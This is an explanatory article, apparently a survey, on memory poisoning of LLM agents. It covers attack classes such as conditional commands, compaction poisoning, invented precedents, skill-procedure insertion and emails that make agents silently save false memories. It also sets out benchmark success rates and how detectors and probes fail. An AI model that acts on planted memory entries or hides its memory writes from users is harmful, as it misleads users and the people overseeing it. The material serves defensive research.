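In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several scanners. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, three automated security services also passed an infected skill from a real campaign, TrojanPony, and the skill was still in a public directory at the time of the research. Three passes are weaker evidence that a skill is safe if the services look for similar things.

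A model that reviews code also reads text that the attacker wrote, and that text may be aimed at the model. ESET advises never letting a single model decide whether code is safe, and treating a refusal or a missing answer as a reason for further checks, as reported in @IT's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*.

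## Instructions planted in memory

A planted instruction does nothing until a model reads and follows it. The attack therefore depends on the agent's behavior much more than an attack using a malicious script does, and it can fail at more points.

### From an email to a changed decision

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

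For that to happen, the agent must write an entry that keeps the meaning of the instruction, a later session must load that entry, and the model must let it change what it does. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it passes all three steps. The entry doesn't have to repeat the email word for word, because a summary with the same meaning works just as well. But the agent might save only that an email about invoices arrived, which loses the instruction. Because the attack can fail at any of the three steps, the probability of harm is a product:

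P(harm) = P(written) × P(loaded | written) × P(followed | written and loaded)

If each of the three factors is 50%, the attack works 12.5% of the time. An attack can therefore have a high success rate at one step and still do little harm overall. Studies also use the same name for rates at different steps. Dash and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of attempts in which the agent writes the attacker's instruction to memory. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from instructions already in memory and counts how many change a later decision, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

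The formula covers one later session, but an entry can affect many. Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, in which the attacker's text appears only once, in one tool's output, and tracked that text through five memory systems. Sometimes a later session loaded the original entry. In other cases the instruction had spread to other entries. For example, an agent that forwards an invoice because of a planted preference may save a record of doing so, which then also carries the instruction. Deleting the original entry would leave this copy in place. All five systems were susceptible, to different degrees.

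### Why a model takes planted text for an instruction

Developers try to show the model where each part of its context came from by tagging it as system, user, tool or the model's own reasoning. The tags also indicate priority. The model should follow the system prompt over the user, and treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags internally. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which tag surrounded a passage. Every passage appeared in every kind of tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The probes gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct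 tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The model had identified the reasoning from its style, even when the tags contradicted it. Text written in the style of a user also still registered mostly as user text when it arrived inside a tool tag.

This confusion predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Besides this correlation, Ye and colleagues have experimental evidence from a test with harmful chat requests. When they reworded the attack text to keep its argument but remove the style it was imitating, success fell from 61% to 10%.

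A model can resist an injected command by recognising either that the text came from a tool or that the request looks like a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly do the latter, since determined human testers often reach success rates near 100% on models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, planted memories may be harder to resist than more obvious attacks, because a note about where to send expense reports looks like ordinary office work, unlike a request for the user's password file.

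Saving text to memory makes the problem worse because the entry usually loses its role tag. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt, so a sentence from a web page can move from the lowest level of authority to the highest. Even a model that tracked the tags perfectly would then give the sentence the authority of the system prompt. Better role perception could stop the agent from saving the sentence, but it can't help afterwards unless the memory store also records the source.

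### MPBench: write rates and follow rates

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones, to measure how often planted content survives. In each attack case, a user gives the agent an everyday task, such as one involving email, files or a calendar, and the material for the task contains one payload. The attacker might aim to collect credentials, get around a login check or steer recommendations.

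After the session, a language model judge checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction, either verbatim or paraphrased. A new session then begins with a request on a related topic, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the planted instruction. Dash and colleagues call the share of responses that do the "retrieval success rate", but the agent must both load the entry and act on it to count as a success, so "follow rate" is a clearer name.

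The cases fall into six classes:

- An explicit command tells the agent outright to remember something.
- A conditional command takes effect once the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
- Salience-driven compaction poisoning repeats a claim so that the agent keeps it when it summarises the session.
- Policy-conformant fact injection presents a falsehood as ordinary knowledge.
- False precedent insertion supplies an invented record of a task that went well.
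- Skill-procedure insertion adds a harmful step to a workflow that the agent then saves as a skill. This class applies only to Hermes.

Dash and colleagues calculated the follow rate only for cases in which the write had succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish. The "Both" columns show these products, calculated from the published rates.

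| Attack class | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: follow | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: write | Hermes: follow | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Fact injection | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
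| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

In the five attack classes tested on both agents, about 44% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Write rates alone would have been misleading. OpenClaw saved conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, but followed them so much less often once saved that the two classes succeeded at nearly the same rate.

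Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from how they handle memory. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it reaches its compaction limit sooner. This matters most for payloads without an obvious command, such as invented facts, which Hermes saved almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. Hermes also loads its memory automatically, whereas OpenClaw has to search its own.

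On Hermes, the entry is in the context whether or not the model searches for it, so the follow rate comes close to measuring the last step alone. The model acted on 93% of the stored conditional commands but only 35% of the invented precedents. OpenClaw's low follow rates are harder to interpret because the model may have read the entry and ignored it, or it may never have searched.

All of these figures come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In practice, a payload from email, Slack or the web would reach the agent through a tool. The researchers instead placed it in a labelled block and told the agent to treat the block as untrusted, which may have made the agent more careful than usual. On the other hand, the later request was always on the topic of the planted entry, which makes retrieval more likely than in ordinary use. The tests also ran without a detector, though the best of the four detectors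 that Dash and colleagues tested flagged only about two-thirds of the payloads.

The follow rate also describes a single later request. If OpenClaw has a 13.8% chance of following a stored conditional command on each relevant request, the chance that it does so at least once in ten requests is 1 − 0.862¹⁰, or about 77%. This assumes the requests are independent, which they probably aren't, since a search that misses an entry once may miss it every time. Still, a low follow rate doesn't make an entry safe if it stays in memory for months.

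### MemHarmBench: when the user asks the agent to adopt a convention

Wang and colleagues studied how a planted rule in memory affects the user's work. In one of their examples, an expense record names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. The researchers then remove the note. When the user later asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent still names Harbor Clearing.

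MemHarmBench contains 288 such cases, made by combining 24 attack templates with 12 settings such as finance, health and code repositories. The victim may be the user, the owner of the project or an outsider who never dealt with the agent. The instruction is in outside content in 192 cases and comes from a collaborator with few privileges in the other 96. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, running each agent with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models were more than a year old at publication.

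When the instructions came from outside content, the rules the agent retained changed 59–76% of later decisions, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.71% of these episodes, the agent made the attacker's choice, formally completed the task and showed no visible anomaly, such as looping or self-contradiction. A user who checks only whether the agent finished the job would usually notice nothing. Success rates also varied with the attacker's aim. Rules that changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan worked in 85% of episodes, but rules that raised the number of attempts an operation could make worked in only 35%.

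These results depend heavily on how the instruction entered memory. In the first session, the user tells the agent to adopt a workflow convention. If the agent saves nothing, the test allows one follow-up message. The agents kept the rule in 75–92% of attempts, so the full attack worked in roughly 50–63% of attempts, according to the published counts. The test is more like a user copying in someone else's configuration file than an agent reading a hostile web page.

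Wang and colleagues also ran smaller experiments without the follow-up message, and retention was lower. In one, the agent had to rank three options, and the planted rule favoured the worst one. When that option was relevant to the user's request, OpenClaw kept the rule in 60% of cases and Claude Code in 50%. When it was less relevant, these rates halved. OpenClaw and Claude Code ranked the option first in 45% and 35% of all cases when it was relevant, and in 20% and 15% when it was less relevant.

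Saved rules lost their effect slowly. With GPT-5, Claude Code followed the planted rule in 35% of all cases when the new request came right after the first session, and in 30% when it came after four unrelated sessions. Images can also carry a rule. Claude Code with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 made the attacker's choice in 40% of cases after it had seen a product picture containing the instruction, compared with 2.5% after a clean picture and 42.5% when the same words appeared as ordinary text.

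The main results can't be attributed to memory alone, because some other files also survived between sessions and an agent could have picked up the rule from those. For OpenClaw, the researchers put selected memory files into a fresh workspace and switched off memory search, so the test left out the step that seems to have protected OpenClaw in MPBench. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the tested models.

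### MemGhost: a single email

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less help. The attacker sends the victim one email and gets no feedback. They assume that an agent handles the inbox, but don't know which model it runs or what is in its memory. They can rehearse beforehand on a similar agent of their own. An attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its visible reply, and acts on the memory in a later session.

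Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases with a working mail server and inboxes that mix harmless messages with one malicious email. The attack system, MemGhost, is a model trained to write these malicious emails. The researchers used 52 cases for training and the other 56 for testing.

When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to go through the inbox, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. They were lower partly because the agent then has to write a reply, which may mention what it saved.

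In the scheduled runs, the Claude agent saved the false memory in 41 of 56 cases and acted on it in 40. OpenClaw saved it in 54 and acted on it in 49. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore better at refusing to save the memory, but once it had saved it, it almost always acted on it.

The choice of cases explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues placed each of 200 candidate false memories directly into OpenClaw's store and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Because this excluded memories that OpenClaw ignored, an arbitrary false memory would succeed less than 87.5% of the time.

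Zhang and colleagues also tried five simple, handwritten attacks on the same 56 cases. None of them got a false memory into GPT-5.4's or Sonnet 4.6's store, but on Grok 4.1 Fast, a plain request to silently save the memory succeeded in 78.6% of the scheduled runs. A test that uses only simple attacks can therefore make a strong model look immune.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, a database that the agent has to search. MemGhost still succeeded in 85.7% of the scheduled runs. This qualifies the lesson from MPBench. Requiring a search may protect the user when the agent is unlikely to search or to find the entry, but it did little here, where the later request was designed to bring up the planted memory.

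Having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done helped more. On OpenClaw, this request cut the success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed that something had happened. On the Claude agent with Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%. The request is easy to add, but it protects only users who read the reply and then remove the entry.

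### Why coding agents resisted in one study

These results seem to conflict with those of Gadgil and colleagues, who found that outside content rarely caused Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files. But their evidence is limited. They tried such attacks during an early exploration, reported no success rates, and concluded only that the attacks do not "trivially succeed".

A cautious policy on saving probably doesn't explain the resistance. In the workspace that Gadgil and colleagues built, the agents had instructions to save anything that might be useful later, even if the user had never mentioned it, without asking for permission. If the early attempts used the same instructions, the agents resisted even though their policy was at least as permissive as the one that made Hermes easy to poison.

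The attacker's skill is the best-supported explanation. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same agent with the same model and cases, none of the handwritten attacks succeeded, but trained ones succeeded 71.4% of the time. If the early attempts by Gadgil and colleagues were closer to the handwritten kind, the two studies agree. Skill made less difference in a study by Yang and colleagues, where using a language model to refine the payloads for each memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

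The studies also set different targets. Gadgil and colleagues tried to get the agent to change trusted files such as CLAUDE.md, which they suspect agents specially protect. In MPBench, an attack succeeded if it put an entry anywhere in the memory store, including a line in an automatic summary. An agent could refuse to add a sentence to its main instruction file and still save it in its notes.

The user's request also matters. Claude Code kept the planted rule in 83–92% of attempts in MemHarmBench, where the user had asked it to adopt a convention, so it is not always reluctant to do so. Finally, the studies used different models. Gadgil and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, none of which appears in the main MPBench or MemHarmBench results. The choice of model can greatly affect the result. In the handwritten attacks on OpenClaw, the same request failed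 every time with GPT-5.4 and usually worked with Grok 4.1 Fast.

Researchers could measure how much each difference contributes by sending trained emails to the agents that Gadgil and colleagues used, giving those agents an ordinary task, and counting edits to the main instruction file separately from other writes. Until then, developers shouldn't rely on an agent's reluctance to edit its own memory as a defence.

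## Detecting planted instructions

Developers who don't want to rely on the agent's own caution can add a detector that checks outside text before the agent reads or saves it. The detector either gives a verdict or removes whatever looks like an instruction. Dash and colleagues ran four detectors on MPBench: a small classifier, a model that rewrites text, a tagger that cuts out commands, and a large model acting as a judge. They didn't test another family of detectors, which read the internal state of the agent's own model. Researchers designed all of these to catch ordinary prompt injection, and memory poisoning has turned out to be much harder to detect.

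### A small trained classifier

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) presented the detector now known as PIGuard. It is a version of DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters that reads text but doesn't generate it. The model converts a passage of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a final layer turns that list into a score for "injection" or "harmless". This takes about 15 milliseconds. GPT-4o took almost eight seconds for the same task and was only slightly more accurate on average.

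Classifiers of this kind easily learn shortcuts. Attack texts contain words like "ignore" so often that a classifier may flag any text that contains them. To measure this, Li and Liu compiled 339 harmless sentences with such words. Meta's PromptGuard, another small classifier, classified only three of them (0.88%) as harmless.

Li and Liu looked for shortcuts in their classifier by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a shortcut. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using the flagged tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. Its accuracy on the 339 sentences rose from 64% to 87%, and it recognised 77% of the attacks in their tests.

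### Removing the instruction

Blocking a whole document because of one suspicious sentence can keep an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it flags something. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while some of the material contains injected instructions. The detector stopped every attack, but the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack fell from 69% to 7%. DataFilter and CommandSans avoid this by deleting the instruction and letting the agent continue.

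DataFilter is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained to copy a text without any injection it contains. Its input is the user's request u and the outside text x, and its output is a cleaned text. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −log P(clean text | u, x; θ)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct clean text. Wang, Chen and colleagues built the training examples from about 19,000 harmless texts, inserting a request from a different example at the beginning, at the end or somewhere in between. The correct output was the original text. They also included texts with no insertion to teach the model to leave clean text unchanged.

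DataFilter cut the success rate of AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack, which presents the attacker's request as an urgent message, from 42.2% to 0.2%. It needs the user's request because harmless text, such as a to-do list, can also contain commands, and only the request shows whether they belong there. This makes DataFilter harder to use on memory, because an agent saves an entry before the user makes the requests it will be used for.

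CommandSans uses a model with 279 million parameters to identify the tokens that belong to instructions to an AI system, then deletes them. It leaves in requests to human readers, such as "email the receipt to me". Das and colleagues trained the basic version on 4,000 ordinary texts in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to AI systems, so its training data contained no attacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this version reduced the attack success rate from 34.7% to 5.8%. A second version, trained partly on attacks, reduced it to 3.5%.

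The tagger is too simple to follow instructions, so attackers can't use hostile text to control it. But removing a command can leave other harmful content behind. When the agent had to answer questions about code in BIPIA, another benchmark, CommandSans neutralised the instructions but left the malicious code in place, and the attack success rate barely changed (35.5% before and 35.0% after).

A later design, *PARSE* (2026), scores how a text claims authority and takes the professional field into account. It starts from an unconfirmed suspicion that CommandSans may delete harmless legal or financial language, such as "shall" in a contract.

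### Asking a large model to judge

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing language model, without further training, to check a text for prompt injections and quote any it finds. The quotation may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the program searches the text for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them. It then deletes the match and passes the rest to the agent.

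The judge model can draw on its training about language and attacks, and it can detect when a passage doesn't fit the user's task. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts on AgentDojo, flagged 0.56% of the clean ones and reduced attack success from 54.5% to zero. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, so a model may be able to detect an injection when prompted to look for one, even though it would often follow the same text while doing another task.

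The results depend heavily on the judge model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injections until Shi and colleagues defined "injection" in its prompt. The miss rate then fell to 16%, but false alarms rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, either flagged most clean texts or missed most attacks, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The 32-billion-parameter version was almost perfect with or without reasoning.

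PromptArmor performed worse when Wang, Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4.1 and a modified prompt and tested it on a different benchmark, InjecAgent. With PromptArmor, 10–11% of attacks on a GPT-4o agent still succeeded, compared with at most 2% with the group's own DataFilter. Both groups have an interest in their own method doing well, so independent tests like MPBench are especially useful.

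### Reading the model's internal state

The detectors above see only text. If the developer runs the agent's model themselves, a detector can also use the numbers the model computes while reading. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a linear probe, which takes the list of numbers h from one layer just before the agent begins its reply and calculates

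z = w · h + b,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, p is the estimated probability that the agent has encountered an injection. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes h anyway.

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that this figure can be misleading. In the usual AgentDojo evaluation, their standard probes scored 0.97–1.00 on six open models. A baseline that used only each text's length and position in the conversation, with no access to the model, scored 0.91–0.98.

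They therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which were harmless notices formatted like the attack. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data and using a slightly different classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. With its threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, the new probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

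Those figures apply to applications the probe had seen in training. In new applications, it caught 82% of the successful attacks. At its default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, which planted preferences more closely resemble. In familiar applications, it also flagged 33% of harmless instructions meant for human readers. A probe with these error rates may still work as a first filter that sends suspicious items to a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

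Attention-based detectors examine a language model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each earlier token receives when the model processes the current one. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such detector, Attention Tracker, which finds heads whose attention moves from the user's task to the injected text during an attack. Attention Tracker flags an attack when attention to the user's task falls below a threshold.

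Several newer designs replace that threshold with a trained classifier. *Attention-based Classification* does this and also tests Attention Tracker in a realistic agent setting. *AlignSentinel* (2026) keeps the attention values from every head and layer, because averaging a few selected heads discards much of the information. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate probes to detect whether the text contains an injection and whether the model is following the injection.

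That last distinction affects which attacks a detector finds. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five internal-state methods to the same 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts. On a Qwen model, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.949 for attacks that succeeded but only 0.691 for those that failed. PIShield, a probe trained to recognise the presence of an injection, had 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. On a second model, Gemma, Attention Tracker again scored higher on successful attacks and PIShield on failed ones.

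For ordinary prompt injection, a detector that responds when the agent obeys the injected instruction seems preferable, because failed attacks do little harm. In the session where a planted memory arrives, however, the agent may complete the user's task correctly and also save a false preference, so its attention may never leave the task. A detector that looks for diverted attention could then miss the payload the only time the original text is available. This is a prediction from how the method works, since none of these studies measured writes to memory.

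### The MPBench comparison

Dash and colleagues tested their four detectors as published, then retrained or adapted all except DataFilter to memory poisoning and tested those three again. The true positive rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged. The last two columns give the detection rates for strong-signal and weak-signal attacks.

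| Detector | Version | True positive rate | False positive rate | Strong-signal attacks flagged | Weak-signal attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Off the shelf | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | Off the shelf | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | Off the shelf | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | Off the shelf | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
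| PIGuard | Retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans | Retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | Adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor is the best of the four off the shelf, but its detection rate falls from 84.44% to 42.50% when the payload has no visible markers. DataFilter flagged a larger share of the harmless items than of the attacks, so on this benchmark a flag from it is evidence that a text is harmless. DataFilter and CommandSans delete text instead of classifying it, and presumably any deletion counted as a flag. If so, they altered about half of the harmless items.

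Retraining almost closed PIGuard's gap between strong-signal and weak-signal attacks. PIGuard now detects weak-signal attacks much more often and strong-signal attacks slightly less often, but it still misses more than half of each, and its false positive rate is sixteen times higher. CommandSans improved on every measure, mainly by deleting far less harmless text. PromptArmor got worse at detecting strong-signal attacks, didn't improve on weak-signal attacks, and raised more false alarms.

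Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a weak-signal payload looks like legitimate content. That is certainly true of payloads such as a planted supplier preference, since none of these detectors receives a record of where the content came from. But the comparison doesn't show how much a better model could detect. PromptArmor used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, and a stronger model might notice that staff don't normally re-enter their passwords at an unfamiliar outside address. The same Llama model generated the test cases, so the results may not carry over to text written by human attackers.

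The test was also fairly small. Nearly all the published rates are consistent with a sample of 300 attacks (180 strong-signal and 120 weak-signal) and 300 harmless items. If so, PIGuard's false positive rate of 0.33% is one false alarm and PromptArmor's 1.00% is three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because nearly everything an agent saves is harmless, even a 1% false positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 candidate entries, 10 of them poisoned, and the detectors perform as they did on MPBench. PromptArmor would catch about 7 of the 10 and raise about 100 false alarms among the other 9,990, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. PIGuard would catch about 4 and raise 33 false alarms, so about 10% of its flags would be right.

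The general formula for the share of correct flags, usually called precision, is

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the share of entries that are poisoned. For PromptArmor, this gives (0.6767 × 0.001) / (0.6767 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999), or 6.3%. If 1% of entries are poisoned instead of 0.1%, the same detector catches about 68 of 100 and raises 99 false alarms, and 41% of its flags are right. The detector hasn't changed at all.

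| Detector | Caught, of 10 poisoned | False alarms, of 9,990 harmless | Correct flags if 0.1% are poisoned | Correct flags if 1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, off the shelf | 3.8 | 33 | 10.4% | 54.0% |
| DataFilter, off the shelf | 2.3 | 5,328 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| CommandSans, off the shelf | 5.2 | 4,496 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| PromptArmor, off the shelf | 6.8 | 100 | 6.3% | 40.6% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 4.8 | 532 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
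| CommandSans, retrained | 6.1 | 866 | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 6.2 | 267 | 2.3% | 18.9% |

Retraining therefore made PIGuard worse for this purpose. For every 10,000 entries, it finds one more poisoned entry but raises about 500 more false alarms. Unless someone reviews those, the system will discard harmless memories, and a reviewer who finds one real case in a hundred flags will probably start approving them without reading them.

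These figures are uncertain because the sample is small. Three false alarms in 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In the example, PromptArmor could therefore raise between 20 and 290 false alarms, and between 2% and 25% of its flags would be right. Developers could estimate their workload more accurately by running the detector on a few thousand of their own harmless entries.

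The share of poisoned entries also varies by source, and is likely to be much lower among notes on the user's own conversations than among skills from a public registry. The same detector can be nearly useless on the notes and worthwhile on the skills, so a precision figure means little without the source of the material.

### Attackers who adapt

In the tests described so far, the attacks were fixed before the detector saw them. A determined attacker can test a text against the detector and revise it until it passes. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences and defeated most of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues accept that the most advanced attackers can break every existing defence, including their own, and they didn't test attacks that use automated optimisation. An attacker can also optimise text against a probe, but Kale and Vishwanath didn't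 examine this.

Defenders reply that a detector doesn't have to be unbeatable to stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for the rest. The claim about careless attackers is well supported. DataFilter and PromptArmor almost eliminated AgentDojo's standard attacks, including some that succeeded more than 40% of the time without a defence. But a detector adds little if the agent's model already resists simple attacks, as GPT-5.4 did in the MemGhost tests.

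The second half has some experimental support. Das and colleagues invited expert attackers to try to get past CommandSans with a single email. The attackers could read the source code and see which passages the tagger had removed, but didn't have the trained weights. Their success rate was 34.4% without the defence and 2.8% with it. The attackers found two approaches that worked. Retraining blocked one, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that the other is a limitation of any defence that looks for instructions.

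Shi and colleagues used an automated tool to evolve attacks against PromptArmor, and only 0.34% of the resulting attacks succeeded. Adapting to PromptArmor also weakened the attacks, which succeeded 37% of the time against an agent without a defence, compared with 70% for attacks evolved without PromptArmor. But the defence's own developers ran this test, and they used only one tool, so the result doesn't show that attacks found by other means would fail.

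Neither experiment involved memory, but the MPBench figures allow a rough estimate of how much a detector would help there. Without a detector, the most effective attack class on Hermes worked from start to finish in about 70% of cases. If PromptArmor removed strong- and weak-signal payloads at its average rates, regardless of how well each would have worked, the attacker's best option would be to plant a step in a skill, which would succeed about 21% of the time. The attacker would then need about five attempts on average instead of one or two.

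Making five attempts is difficult if each requires a convincing document that the victim chooses to open, but it takes almost no effort if each is an automated email. More attempts also increase the chance of discovery. PromptArmor would flag at least one of five weak-signal payloads about 94% of the time, if each had an independent chance of being caught. That helps only if somebody picks out the flag from the false alarms, which outnumber correct flags by about fifteen to one at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

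An attacker may also need to work out how to get past a detector only once. PIGuard and DataFilter are public, so an attacker can test as many versions of a text as they like without alerting anyone, then send one that passes to every agent that uses the same detector. Keeping a detector private or retraining it often limits this testing, but doesn't help against a false preference that reads exactly like a real one.

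## False facts, invented precedents and planted preferences

If an agent stores a fraudster's phone number as the IT help desk's new number, it may send the next employee with a login problem to the fraudster, even though the stored entry contains no code or instructions. An invented company policy, a made-up record of a past success or a preference the user never expressed can do similar harm. Dash and colleagues explain that agents save such entries because they look like valid facts, policies or past experiences.

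### Why the text can't show whether a claim is true

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, gives the example of a user who has 20 Spotify playlists and a planted memory with the number as 15. If a second user really does have 15, their true memory can be worded exactly like the first user's false one, so no classifier that sees only the text can tell them apart.

In the earlier example of the preferred supplier, knowing who wrote the entry was enough. With a factual claim, someone also has to check it against the facts, because an honest source can be mistaken and an unknown website can be right.

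A language model can reject a claim that contradicts general knowledge, or a "policy" of reading passwords out to callers, without knowing anything about the user. It has much less information for checking a company's bank details or internal contacts, which are also the facts attackers gain most from faking.

Karunanidhi measured the effect of false memories on Aegis, a memory system made by his own company, Quantify Labs. Aegis checks each write in four stages, the last of which uses a language model. The best version caught 83.2% of a standard set of prompt injections but refused none of 360 false memories. Claude Haiku 4.5, which this version also uses in its fourth stage, wrote the false memories in a single pass, without testing them against Aegis. They made up only 1.2% of the store, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

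The attack was more concentrated than the 1.2% figure suggests. The attacker knew the 120 test questions and planted three false entries for each, worded to resemble the question. The system retrieved 15 entries per question, and on average 20% of them, or three, were false, so all three planted entries must have appeared every time. An attacker who had to guess what the user would ask would do less damage, though guessing may be easy if the assistant has a narrow job.

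### Fabricated memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested whether a document can make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The attacker controls the document but cannot read or edit the assistant's memory, and takes no part in later sessions. One planted memory was that the user prefers job offers without a clause on liability for protective equipment. An assistant with this memory could leave the clause out of every contract it drafts.

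The researchers built 700 pairs of documents and false memories, drawing the documents from 15 sources, including novels, emails, code and court cases. The memory was meant to change how the assistant talks to the user in 500 pairs, and what an agent does with its tools in the other 200. They tested six models, both with the assistant deciding what to save and with a separate memory manager reading the conversation and deciding.

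They then tested 400 of the memories in new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a related topic. To compare the models fairly, the researchers put the false memories into the store themselves, alongside harmless ones. In each table cell, the first figure is for memories about conversation and the second is for memories about tool use. The last two columns cover related requests only.

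| Model | Assistant saved it | Memory manager saved it | Later session loaded it | Model followed it once loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 80.4% / 61.5% | 94% / 98% | 42% / 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 75.0% / 46.5% | 92% / 96% | 54% / 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 13.6% / 5.5% | 91% / 94% | 69% / 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 54.2% / 59.0% | 90% / 95% | 83% / 89% |
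| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78.8% / 65.0% | 91% / 95% | 78% / 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 86.4% / 82.5% | 95% / 95% | 85% / 80% |

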